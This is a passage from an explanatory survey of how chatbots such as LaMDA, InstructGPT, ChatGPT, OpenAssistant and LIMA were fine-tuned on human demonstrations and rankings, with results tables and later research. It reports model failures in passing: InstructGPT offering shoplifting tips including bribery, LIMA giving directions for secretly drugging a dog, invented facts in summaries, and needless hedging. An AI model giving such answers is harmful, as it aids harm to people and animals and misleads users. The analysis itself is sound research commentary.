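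3. LaMDA sent the same query again, which brought up the next result. It mentioned that she had practiced Japanese flower arranging before she turned to sculpture.
4. The final reply called her life course "so inspiring", mentioned the flower arranging and linked to the gallery.

The correction removed the claim about Miró, which neither result supported. But the enthusiasm in the new reply comes from the search result, and the reply no longer answers the question of what LaMDA thinks of the sculptures.

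### What corrections teach

A correction starts from the model's own draft, so the training data contains the mistakes this model makes. Demonstrations written from scratch may never include those mistakes.

Later research on models that carry out long tasks indirectly supports LaMDA's method. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model start fixing a software bug and a stronger model take over at a random point. They kept only successful attempts and trained the weaker model on the stronger one's turns. This gave relative improvements of 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one over training on the stronger model's complete solutions. Konuk, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2026) report similar benefits in *PivotOPD*, where a teacher model corrects a decisive mistake and guides the next few turns.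 The support is indirect because both studies used models as the experts and neither was about conversation.

Corrections work less well if people fix only part of what is wrong. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate people editing summaries, then measured how much editing a trained model's summaries still needed. The score (lower is better) was 0.95 without training, 0.54 after SFT on thorough edits and 0.93 after SFT on partial ones. Training on preference pairs, with the edited version as the chosen reply, scored 0.83 with partial edits but 1.08 with thorough ones, worse than no training. LaMDA's crowdworkers were checking facts, so their rewritten replies could keep other faults, which SFT would train the model to imitate.

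A model trained on human rewrites may also learn to copy the draft instead of correcting it. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 14,461 replies that people had edited in response to written feedback, and trained a model to make such edits. It returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear problems. The researchers suspect this happened because people keep most of a draft when they edit it, so a model can predict most of the tokens by copying. The copying stopped after they added reinforcement learning based on comparisons of good edits with bad or missing ones. LaMDA's rewriting task also puts the draft in the input, so LaMDA could have learned to copy it too.

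A model can do the rewriting instead of people. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they disliked and say why, and a model then rewrote those passages one at a time. Preference pairs made from the versions before and after each change worked better than pairs made by asking people to choose between two whole replies.

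### Results by model size

Crowdworkers judged the quality of LaMDA's replies to 1,477 short dialogues, the safety of its replies to 1,458 provocative messages, and the factual support for its replies to 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. *Groundedness* is measured only on replies that make claims about the outside world, and is the share of them whose claims a known source supports. *Informativeness* is the share of all replies that make such supported claims, so small talk lowers it.

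| Model | Safe | Grounded | Informative | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 2B | 84.8% | 45.0% | 29.2% | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Base, 8B | 87.5% | 47.1% | 29.5% | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% |
| Base, 137B | 88.0% | 57.9% | 41.3% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Quality and safety training only, 137B | 94.6% | 67.9% | 50.5% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| LaMDA, 2B | 93.8% | 53.0% | 41.8% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% |
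| LaMDA, 8B | 93.5% | 64.6% | 50.2% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 22.2% |
| LaMDA, 137B | 95.2% | 73.2% | 62.3% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Fine-tuning improved safety much more than increasing model size did. The smallest LaMDA gave safe replies 93.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for a base model nearly seventy times as large. Size mattered more for factual grounding, where the smallest LaMDA scored lower than the largest base model even though it could look things up.

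Most of the improvement in groundedness came before LaMDA learned to use the toolset. Quality and safety training raised it by 10.0 percentage points, and the lookup training added 5.3. One likely reason is that quality raters were told to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, so the quality scores already penalized some errors. The lookup training raised informativeness more, by 11.8 points.

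The largest LaMDA model cited a web address in 65% of the replies that needed one, but a link doesn't guarantee a correct answer. LaMDA correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183, a sum written in a form its calculator could process. But when a user asked how many of 184,624 apples were left after giving away 18,371, it answered six and linked to a homework site. In another chat, it correctly said that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then claimed that he had brought back moon rocks.

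The researchers also tested whether LaMDA could play Mount Everest, by starting a chat with a greeting from the mountain. The base model stayed in character almost as well as LaMDA, in 85% of messages compared with 91%, but only 18% of its messages were helpful, compared with 65%. For example, when a user asked how tall it was, the base model replied, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet."

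LaMDA's replies were interesting more often than crowdworkers' replies to the same messages. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline because they had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies. The workers still did better than LaMDA on safety, and on groundedness when they could use the search tools.

Safety improved on average, but nearly one in twenty of the largest model's replies to provocative messages was still unsafe. Thoppilan and colleagues caution that most of the people probing LaMDA found common problems and missed rare ones, which could be more serious. The safety test came from the same adversarial conversations as the training data, so it probably misses rare failures too.

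As with BlenderBot, LaMDA's replies can be inoffensive but still unhelpful. When a user wrote that they were depressed, the base model suggested a walk, then calling a friend, then seeing a psychiatrist, while LaMDA suggested watching a stand-up show to forget about it.

### How much the demonstrations contributed

The table compares whole systems, and LaMDA's discriminators filtered and ranked its drafts in every test. The base model also chose among 16 drafts, but by their probability and length, without using human ratings. Without scores for the fine-tuned generator alone, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better drafts and how much from better selection.

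An OpenAI experiment suggests that selecting among candidate answers can matter a lot. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser, and trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. People preferred the reward model's pick from 64 answers to a single answer from the same demonstration-trained model 68% of the time. Both answers came from a model trained on the same demonstrations, so the advantage came from generating more answers and selecting among them.

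The filter probably accounts for much of LaMDA's gain in safety. With BlenderBot, a separate classifier had helped far more against hostile users than polite demonstrations had. LaMDA's 800,000 selected turns were probably better training material than BlenderBot's four datasets because the discriminators had checked them for safety, but nobody had chosen them to show how to respond to hostile users.

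The lookups depend much more on demonstrations. A filter can only choose among the drafts a model generates, and a base model hasn't been trained to write queries in the format that LaMDA's toolset requires. Nakano and colleagues collected their demonstrations for the same reason, since GPT-3 couldn't use the browser's commands. The best evidence that demonstrations helped LaMDA is therefore the 11.8-point rise in informativeness after the lookup training. But that training also included 9,000 turns labeled correct or incorrect, which trained the model to rank its own lookups and rewrites.

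## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: written answers, then ranked ones

OpenAI's InstructGPT research comes closer than the LaMDA results to measuring the effect of demonstrations alone. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers contractors had written, trained another version with RLHF on the contractors' rankings, and compared the two on the same prompts. People clearly preferred the RLHF version, but the version trained only on demonstrations invented fewer facts and was usually less toxic.

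### Choosing and instructing the contractors

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The work included offensive and upsetting text, so the researchers looked for people who would notice such text and respond to it well. Candidates did four things:

- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
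- They ranked several model replies to the same prompt, which the researchers had also labeled.
- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts that needed tact, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive text.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two tasks and an average score of 6 on the third, but the final choice was partly subjective. They included the last question because they could not legally hire by demographic group. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

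Screening contractors for agreement with the researchers favors people who share the researchers' judgment. Even so, the chosen contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired without screening, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The screening therefore probably didn't produce the main result.

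The researchers kept revising their instructions to the contractors. While producing training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. This change matters a lot for the results because the contractors judged the models by a different standard from the one they had used to train them.

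Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training because they weren't ready to teach the model to refuse. How much risk is acceptable depends on the application, and they worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing harmless ones. As a result, when someone in one of their examples asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offers several tips, including bribing an employee.

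Under the evaluation guidelines, a helpful reply answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful reply corrects false premises, so a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should say that she didn't, rather than that the reasons are unclear. Contractors could favor a slightly less truthful or harmless reply if it was much more helpful, except on high-stakes subjects such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they considered which reply they would want from a customer assistant.

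A guideline has little effect if the prompts rarely give contractors a reason to apply it. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it's important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. They suspect that the training set had too few questions with false premises. InstructGPT also often hedged on easy questions, possibly because another guideline had contractors reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began by saying that nobody could predict this accurately.

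### Three kinds of prompt

To train the first InstructGPT model, the researchers needed prompts that read like instructions, and GPT-3's users didn't send many of those. So the contractors wrote their own, of three kinds:

- **Plain prompts** could be about any task, as long as the tasks varied.
- **Few-shot prompts** had an instruction and several examples of it. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with a set of tweets marked positive or negative.
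- **User-based prompts** followed the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A separate contractor first rewrote the applications as vague tasks, to protect the applicants' privacy.

In early 2021, OpenAI gave customers a model trained on these demonstrations and could then collect the prompts they typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and kept no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer.

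The final demonstration set has 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. The set is less varied than its size suggests because the researchers made several training examples from each few-shot prompt. If a contractor wrote ten labeled tweets, the researchers could make ten examples, each with one tweet to label and the other nine as context.

Most of the written answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. One prompt was a recipe for stuffed zucchini with a request for a shopping list, and the contractor answered with a list of nine ingredients.

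Another prompt included a news article about unemployment and asked for one good trend and one bad one, as bullet points with exact rules for capitals and periods. The contractor followed the rules but wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000. The figure in the article was 866,000. SFT trains the model to produce the wrong number along with the rest of the answer.

### Why training ran for sixteen epochs

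Ouyang and colleagues trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes over the whole set. The *validation loss*, measured on demonstrations they had kept out of training, got worse after the first epoch. Developers often stop training when this happens, because it suggests that the model is memorizing its examples.

Ouyang and colleagues carried on training because people preferred the replies that longer training produced, and the reward model, which predicts people's preferences, scored them higher. They found that the reward model's scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did, so they used those scores to choose the final version.

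The InstructGPT paper doesn't explain why the two measures disagree, but a likely reason is that validation loss depends on the exact words one contractor chose. Suppose a held-out answer begins with "Yes", and further training lowers the model's probability for that word from 0.2 to 0.02 because the model now puts most of its probability on an equally good opening. The loss on that word rises from 1.61 to 3.91, but a user, who sees only the model's answer, would find it just as good.

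Choosing the version this way also gave the demonstration-only model some indirect help from rankings, because the reward model used to choose it was trained on them.

### Training on rankings

For the rankings, contractors saw between four and nine replies to the same prompt and put them in order. Nine replies give 36 preference pairs. The ranking set covers 33,207 training prompts, and most of the replies came from models that had trained only on demonstrations. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

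$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $r$ is the score it gives a reply and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the researchers set the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations to zero.

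PPO training then used 31,144 customer prompts, with a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. That starting point was a separate copy of GPT-3, not the 16-epoch model. The copy had trained on the demonstrations for two epochs, with some pretraining text mixed in.

So the two models differ in the prompts they saw as well as in whether they had RLHF. Only 1,430 of the prompts in the demonstration set came from customers, compared with 26,584 in the ranking set and all of those used for PPO. The main test also used customer prompts, so some of InstructGPT's advantage may come from its extra training on them. A fairer test of the methods would need a model trained on demonstrations for a similar number of customer prompts, but the researchers didn't collect those demonstrations.

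### Demonstrations alone compared with RLHF

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. Contractors compared each model's replies with those of the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. They preferred the replies of the InstructGPT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

The demonstration-only model was still a large improvement on GPT-3. The contractors also judged it better than GPT-3 prompted with carefully chosen examples. Training it took about 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. RLHF raised this to about 1.6%.

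Results on more specific measures are mixed. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a January 2022 post announcing the models, and combine results across model sizes. The toxicity scores are Ouyang and colleagues' figures for the largest models.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
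| Invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity when told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity with no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity when told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

**Instruction following.** Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and was better at obeying explicit limits, such as answering in two paragraphs or fewer. They do not give a figure for its lead over the model trained only on demonstrations. On the closest published measure, suitability as a customer assistant, that lead was only 2.2 percentage points, and demonstrations alone had already produced most of the improvement over GPT-3.

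Contractors checked for invented facts in tasks like summarization, where the reply should use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT invented facts more than twice as often as the demonstration-only model. Ouyang and colleagues give InstructGPT's rate as 21%, which would make the gap wider.

The zucchini recipe is an example of such an error. The contractor had listed nine ingredients. InstructGPT wrote a longer list that called for a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, although the recipe gave no amount for either. The longer list looks more useful for shopping, and a contractor who put helpfulness first might well rank it higher. The demonstration-only model had learned from short answers, which give a model less opportunity to invent details. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

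The result is different for questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, InstructGPT scored twice as high as the demonstration-only model. The demonstration-only model often avoided false statements by saying very little. When the prompt told the largest models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 85.2% of the demonstration-only model's answers were true, compared with 61.0% of InstructGPT's. But only 20.6% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 31.5% of InstructGPT's. These last figures come from an automatic grader, which the researchers acknowledge scored the RLHF models too highly.

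**Toxicity.** Each model continued sentences from a set that deliberately included many toxic ones, and the Perspective API software scored the results. When told to be polite, the demonstration-only model and InstructGPT were about equally toxic. With no instruction, the demonstration-only model was slightly less toxic, and InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT, which had become better at following instructions, was far more toxic than either of the others.

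Contractors also rated the demonstration-only model the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least and found them the least natural. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been writing very short or broken replies. Even an empty reply would be rated nontoxic, so the model's rating isn't good evidence that demonstrations taught it to handle toxic text well.

Training on demonstrations also weakened some of GPT-3's existing skills less than RLHF did. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test scored out of 100, the largest GPT-3 model got 64.3 without examples in the prompt. The demonstration-only model got 57.7, and RLHF by itself brought the score down to 43.7. Continuing to train on pretraining text during RLHF raised it to 59.9. The version called InstructGPT includes this step, but it still did slightly worse than the demonstration-only model at translating French to English.

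### The comparison with FLAN and T0

Other researchers had already built much larger instruction-tuning sets, FLAN and T0, from public language-processing datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and used the reward model to choose the best version.

On customers' prompts, InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time, while FLAN beat that same baseline 29.8% of the time and T0 26.8%. In direct comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

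The 29.8% and 26.8% win rates are better evidence of the value of demonstrations, because neither model in those comparisons was trained with RLHF. For these customers, fewer than 13,000 prompts with written answers produced a better model than about 900,000 examples from either public collection. Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than their baseline, which seems too mild for win rates below 30%.

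The InstructGPT paper gives two reasons for the result. First, public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, like classification and questions with a known answer, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal, which has no single correct answer. Second, the inputs in public datasets are less varied than real users' requests.

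The test favored OpenAI's data. Its prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, and the judges included contractors who had produced the training data. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group toward people with connections to OpenAI. The FLAN and T0 models might have done better on requests for classification or short factual answers.

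Training on public tasks still helped, since both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with good examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues expect that the most broadly capable instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

### ChatGPT: one person writes both sides

Each InstructGPT demonstration was a single answer. Some prompts contained a chat transcript for the model to continue, but only about 8% of customers' requests were chats. A set of single answers has few examples of a follow-up question or of an assistant admitting that its previous message was wrong.

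For ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers write both sides of whole conversations, with a model suggesting replies for the assistant's side. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

Writing both sides makes it easy to produce a coherent conversation that shows a particular skill. A trainer can have the assistant make a mistake, have the user point it out, and then write a good correction. But the trainer knows what the user means and what is coming next, so the conversations may contain fewer misunderstandings than real ones. This might be one reason ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant, though OpenAI would have preferred it to ask.

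The suggestions save time, and they may also bring the model's habits into the demonstrations. OpenAI didn't publish how often trainers used them.

OpenAI mixed the new dialogues with the InstructGPT data, after converting that data into dialogue format. It didn't publish the format, but a simple conversion of the zucchini example would look like this:

| Text | In the InstructGPT data | In a dialogue |
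|---|---|---|
| Create a shopping list from this recipe, followed by the recipe | Prompt | User's message |
| Zucchini, beef, onion, mushroom, peppers, cheese, ketchup, salt, pepper | Contractor's answer | Assistant's message |

Only the labels around the words change. The model still learns to write the shopping list, but now as one side's turn in a conversation. A shared format also removes an obvious clue to which dataset an example came from. BlenderBot's researchers had found that models can rely on such clues and pay less attention to what the user says.

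Other prompts are harder to convert. A few-shot prompt with ten labeled tweets could become one long user message, or each tweet and its label could become an earlier exchange between user and assistant. Chat transcripts present a similar choice. One of Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts describes Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically, and includes a few of its replies. In one, Marv complains about being asked how many pounds are in a kilogram. If a developer turned those replies into assistant messages and counted them in the loss, the new chatbot would learn to answer the way Marv does.

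After this supervised training, OpenAI also collected rankings from conversations. It took chats between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO and repeated the process several times. Trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked more thorough, which OpenAI gives as one reason ChatGPT was often too wordy.

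### What OpenAI did not disclose

InstructGPT is fairly well documented, but Ouyang and colleagues state in the conference version of their paper that they left out the code, the data, the contractors' hourly wage and the total amount paid. They print only excerpts from the guidelines for judging replies, so readers can't see exactly what a contractor had in mind when writing a demonstration.

OpenAI didn't say how many dialogues the trainers wrote for ChatGPT, what guidelines they followed, or in what proportion it mixed the dialogues with the older data. It also didn't explain how it taught the model to refuse inappropriate requests, which it had mostly not asked InstructGPT's contractors to demonstrate. It published no comparison between ChatGPT and a version trained only on the demonstrations, so outsiders can't tell how much of ChatGPT's conversational skill came from the written dialogues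 and how much from the rankings.

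## OpenAssistant and LIMA: how many conversations, and written by whom

OpenAI didn't publish the dialogues used to train ChatGPT, so researchers elsewhere had to make their own. OpenAssistant, an open-source project from 2023, had more than 13,500 volunteers write and rate conversations. LIMA, a model from the same year by a team led by Meta, was trained on 1,000 examples that the researchers had selected or written. LIMA's performance matters because, if 1,000 examples are enough, much of the volunteers' work was unnecessary.

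### Conversations that branch

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversation trees. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, and others answer it as the assistant. Someone then writes a follow-up to each answer as the user, and the process repeats. The project later set a target of nine messages per tree, which fits an opening prompt, two answers, a follow-up to each answer, and two answers to each follow-up. Such a tree contains four complete conversations that share a beginning. Volunteers can also rank the answers at each branch, because those answers all respond to the same message.

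The website gave each volunteer one message to write at a time, so little was lost when someone quit. Volunteers therefore usually replied to a stranger's message, whereas ChatGPT's trainers had written both sides of a conversation.

Writing opening prompts was so popular that OpenAssistant held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt. The 10,968 finished trees contain 92,365 messages. The whole dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish.

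### Guidelines, reviews and rankings

Under the guidelines, volunteers playing the assistant were supposed to check facts against credible sources and warn users about risky subjects such as medicine, law and chemistry. If a user asked for an opinion, they were supposed to give at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. Kilcher and colleagues didn't want the assistant to refuse whole categories of request, so they asked volunteers to explain the danger where possible and refuse only illegal or highly inappropriate requests. Volunteers could propose changes to these rules during the project.

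Under the later settings, three volunteers reviewed each message. They marked spam, hate speech and personal information, and could rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale. Moderators handled the flagged messages, using a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints. Contributors earned points for finishing tasks, and more if others ranked their answers highly.

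Volunteers often ranked the same answers differently. Kilcher and colleagues merged three rankings into one with a voting method that counts how many people prefer each answer to each other answer. Suppose two people rank three answers A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. Everyone puts C last, and two out of three prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The method then keeps the strongest majorities and ignores the one that would complete the circle. The merged order doesn't record whether a choice was unanimous or two to one, so a reward model trained on it doesn't get that information.

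### How the OpenAssistant models performed

The researchers fine-tuned several open base models. The table shows two versions of Falcon 40B, one trained only on the top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations and the other on a mix of OpenAssistant and other instruction datasets. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Language understanding | Chat rating from a language model | OpenAI Evals | Coding (HumanEval) |
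|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, base | 72.29 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked conversations | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, mixture | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | not tested | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The version trained only on volunteers' best conversations got a higher chat rating than ChatGPT, but it was far worse at coding and on OpenAI's set of test tasks. Adding other datasets improved both scores but lowered the chat rating. Evidently, a chatbot can look very good in conversation while lacking many of ChatGPT's abilities.

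Kilcher and colleagues write that their models consistently beat the base models, but one of their versions of the smaller Pythia 12B scored 60.28 on language understanding, slightly below the base model's 60.33.

RLHF also helped less than it had helped InstructGPT. It raised the chat rating of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 979 to 1068, but the model's coding score fell from 0.20 to 0.15. One possible reason is that the volunteers ranked answers written by people, while InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers written by models, so their reward model was trained on the kinds of mistakes it would later score.

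### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) based *LIMA* on what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skills it needs and fine-tuning mostly shows it which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough. They looked for varied prompts with answers in a consistent style.

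| Source | Examples | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories and poems from Reddit | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

People wrote most of these answers to help strangers online, not for a chatbot. The researchers kept only Stack Exchange answers that users had rated highly, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They picked the Reddit texts by hand. They wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The wikiHow articles make up about half of the answer text because they are long, while the researchers' own writing makes up about a tenth.

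Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set and compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. Crowdworkers judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

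These percentages count ties in LIMA's favor, so GPT-4's answer was strictly better 57% of the time. The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. One group of the paper's authors wrote 200 of the training prompts and another wrote 230 of the test prompts, but the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

LIMA was less reliable with harmful requests. Its training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with answers that fully or partly refused. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into a noisy dog's food, LIMA replied, "I have used Benadryl," and gave directions. The reply sounds like a forum post, even though the researchers had removed first-person answers from the Stack Exchange data. The base model had probably learned this voice in pretraining, and fine-tuning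 on 1,000 examples didn't remove it.

### Quality, variety, quantity and thirty dialogues

Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of examples to find out what made the examples effective. They had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6.

- **Quality.** Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones.
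- **Variety.** The filtered Stack Exchange answers also worked better than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all respond to "how to" questions.
- **Quantity.** Making the Stack Exchange set up to 16 times larger brought no clear improvement.

The variety test's result is the least certain, because the two websites differ in more than their questions. The quantity test used more data from one source, so it doesn't show whether 16 times as many examples would help if they included new kinds.

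None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange. The model could still hold a conversation and refer to earlier messages, but by the third exchange it had failed to do what the user asked in 6 of 10 test chats. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, including 10 they wrote themselves and 20 they edited from Stack Exchange comment threads.

Training LIMA on all 1,030 examples raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In one chat, the original LIMA wrote an essay about watching the moon landing, and when the user asked for a summary, it mostly repeated the opening sentence. The new version summarized its own story in bullet points.

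Each test used only ten chats, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that the base model could already follow a conversation and needed only a few examples of doing so as an assistant. If so, adding a handful of examples in a missing format may help more than thousands in a familiar one.

### Is fine-tuning mainly about style?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their demonstrations came from a model, as many later ones would, but they used the same kind of training as LIMA. The results looked excellent at first, with crowdworkers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

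Most of that success came from style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, the fine-tuned model produced an overview, a neat list and a closing summary, but everything in the answer was wrong.

The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on varied ChatGPT conversations lowered this to 15, while training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers raised it to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. The test requires an exact match, so a model that gives chatty answers can lose points even when those answers are correct. Format may therefore account for some of the difference between 15 and 27.

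Gudibande and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge. But the Gudibande results weaken LIMA's main evidence, people's preferences between answers, because non-experts can easily miss confidently stated mistakes.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this using LIMA's data. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the math copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time.

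They also counted each type of mistake models made as the training set grew. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. So a training set can be large enough to teach a model the format of a good answer but too small to teach it the reasoning.

Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layer of base Llama 2 models to copy the official chat versions. This layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The altered models recovered all of the chat versions' gain in safety, an average of 78% of the gain in truthfulness, and 58% of the gain in math. On one bakery problem, the altered model set out its steps as neatly as the chat version but added $204, $160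 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

Their safety results also include models trained on LIMA's examples. The 7-billion-parameter base model had a harm score of 3.84, compared with 1.00 for the chat version. Training the base model on LIMA raised its score to 4.63. Refusing harmful requests may take only a shallow change to the model, but the training examples still have to demonstrate refusals, and only 13 of LIMA's did.

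The number of examples needed to teach a skill also depends on the base model. For *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained a model on 817 difficult math problems with detailed solutions, and it scored 57.1% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Earlier models trained on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5%. Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to newer base models, which are pretrained on much more mathematics, and to models now being able to reason at greater length. Finding the problems also took a lot of work, since they filtered them from tens of millions with the help of stronger models.

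Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that researchers had been disagreeing partly because nobody had defined "superficial". They propose measuring the shortest computer program that makes a given model good enough at a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

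Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, $\theta$ is the base model, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or parameter changes it contains. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for Olmo 3 32B to reach 72.2% on school math problems. Without such a program, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But the smaller SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best math score. So whether fine-tuning is superficial depends on the model and on how good the result has to be. The measure also doesn't include the work of finding the program, so a small program size doesn't mean that people can write the right demonstrations quickly.

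Other results also show diminishing returns, but not always at LIMA's scale. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that carefully chosen subsets beat the full dataset, and that adding examples past a certain point could make models worse. In *HSS-Synth* (2026), which trained models on synthetic data about the humanities and social sciences, knowledge scores leveled off at about 23,000 examples and human-preference scores at about 46,000, while instruction following took even more.

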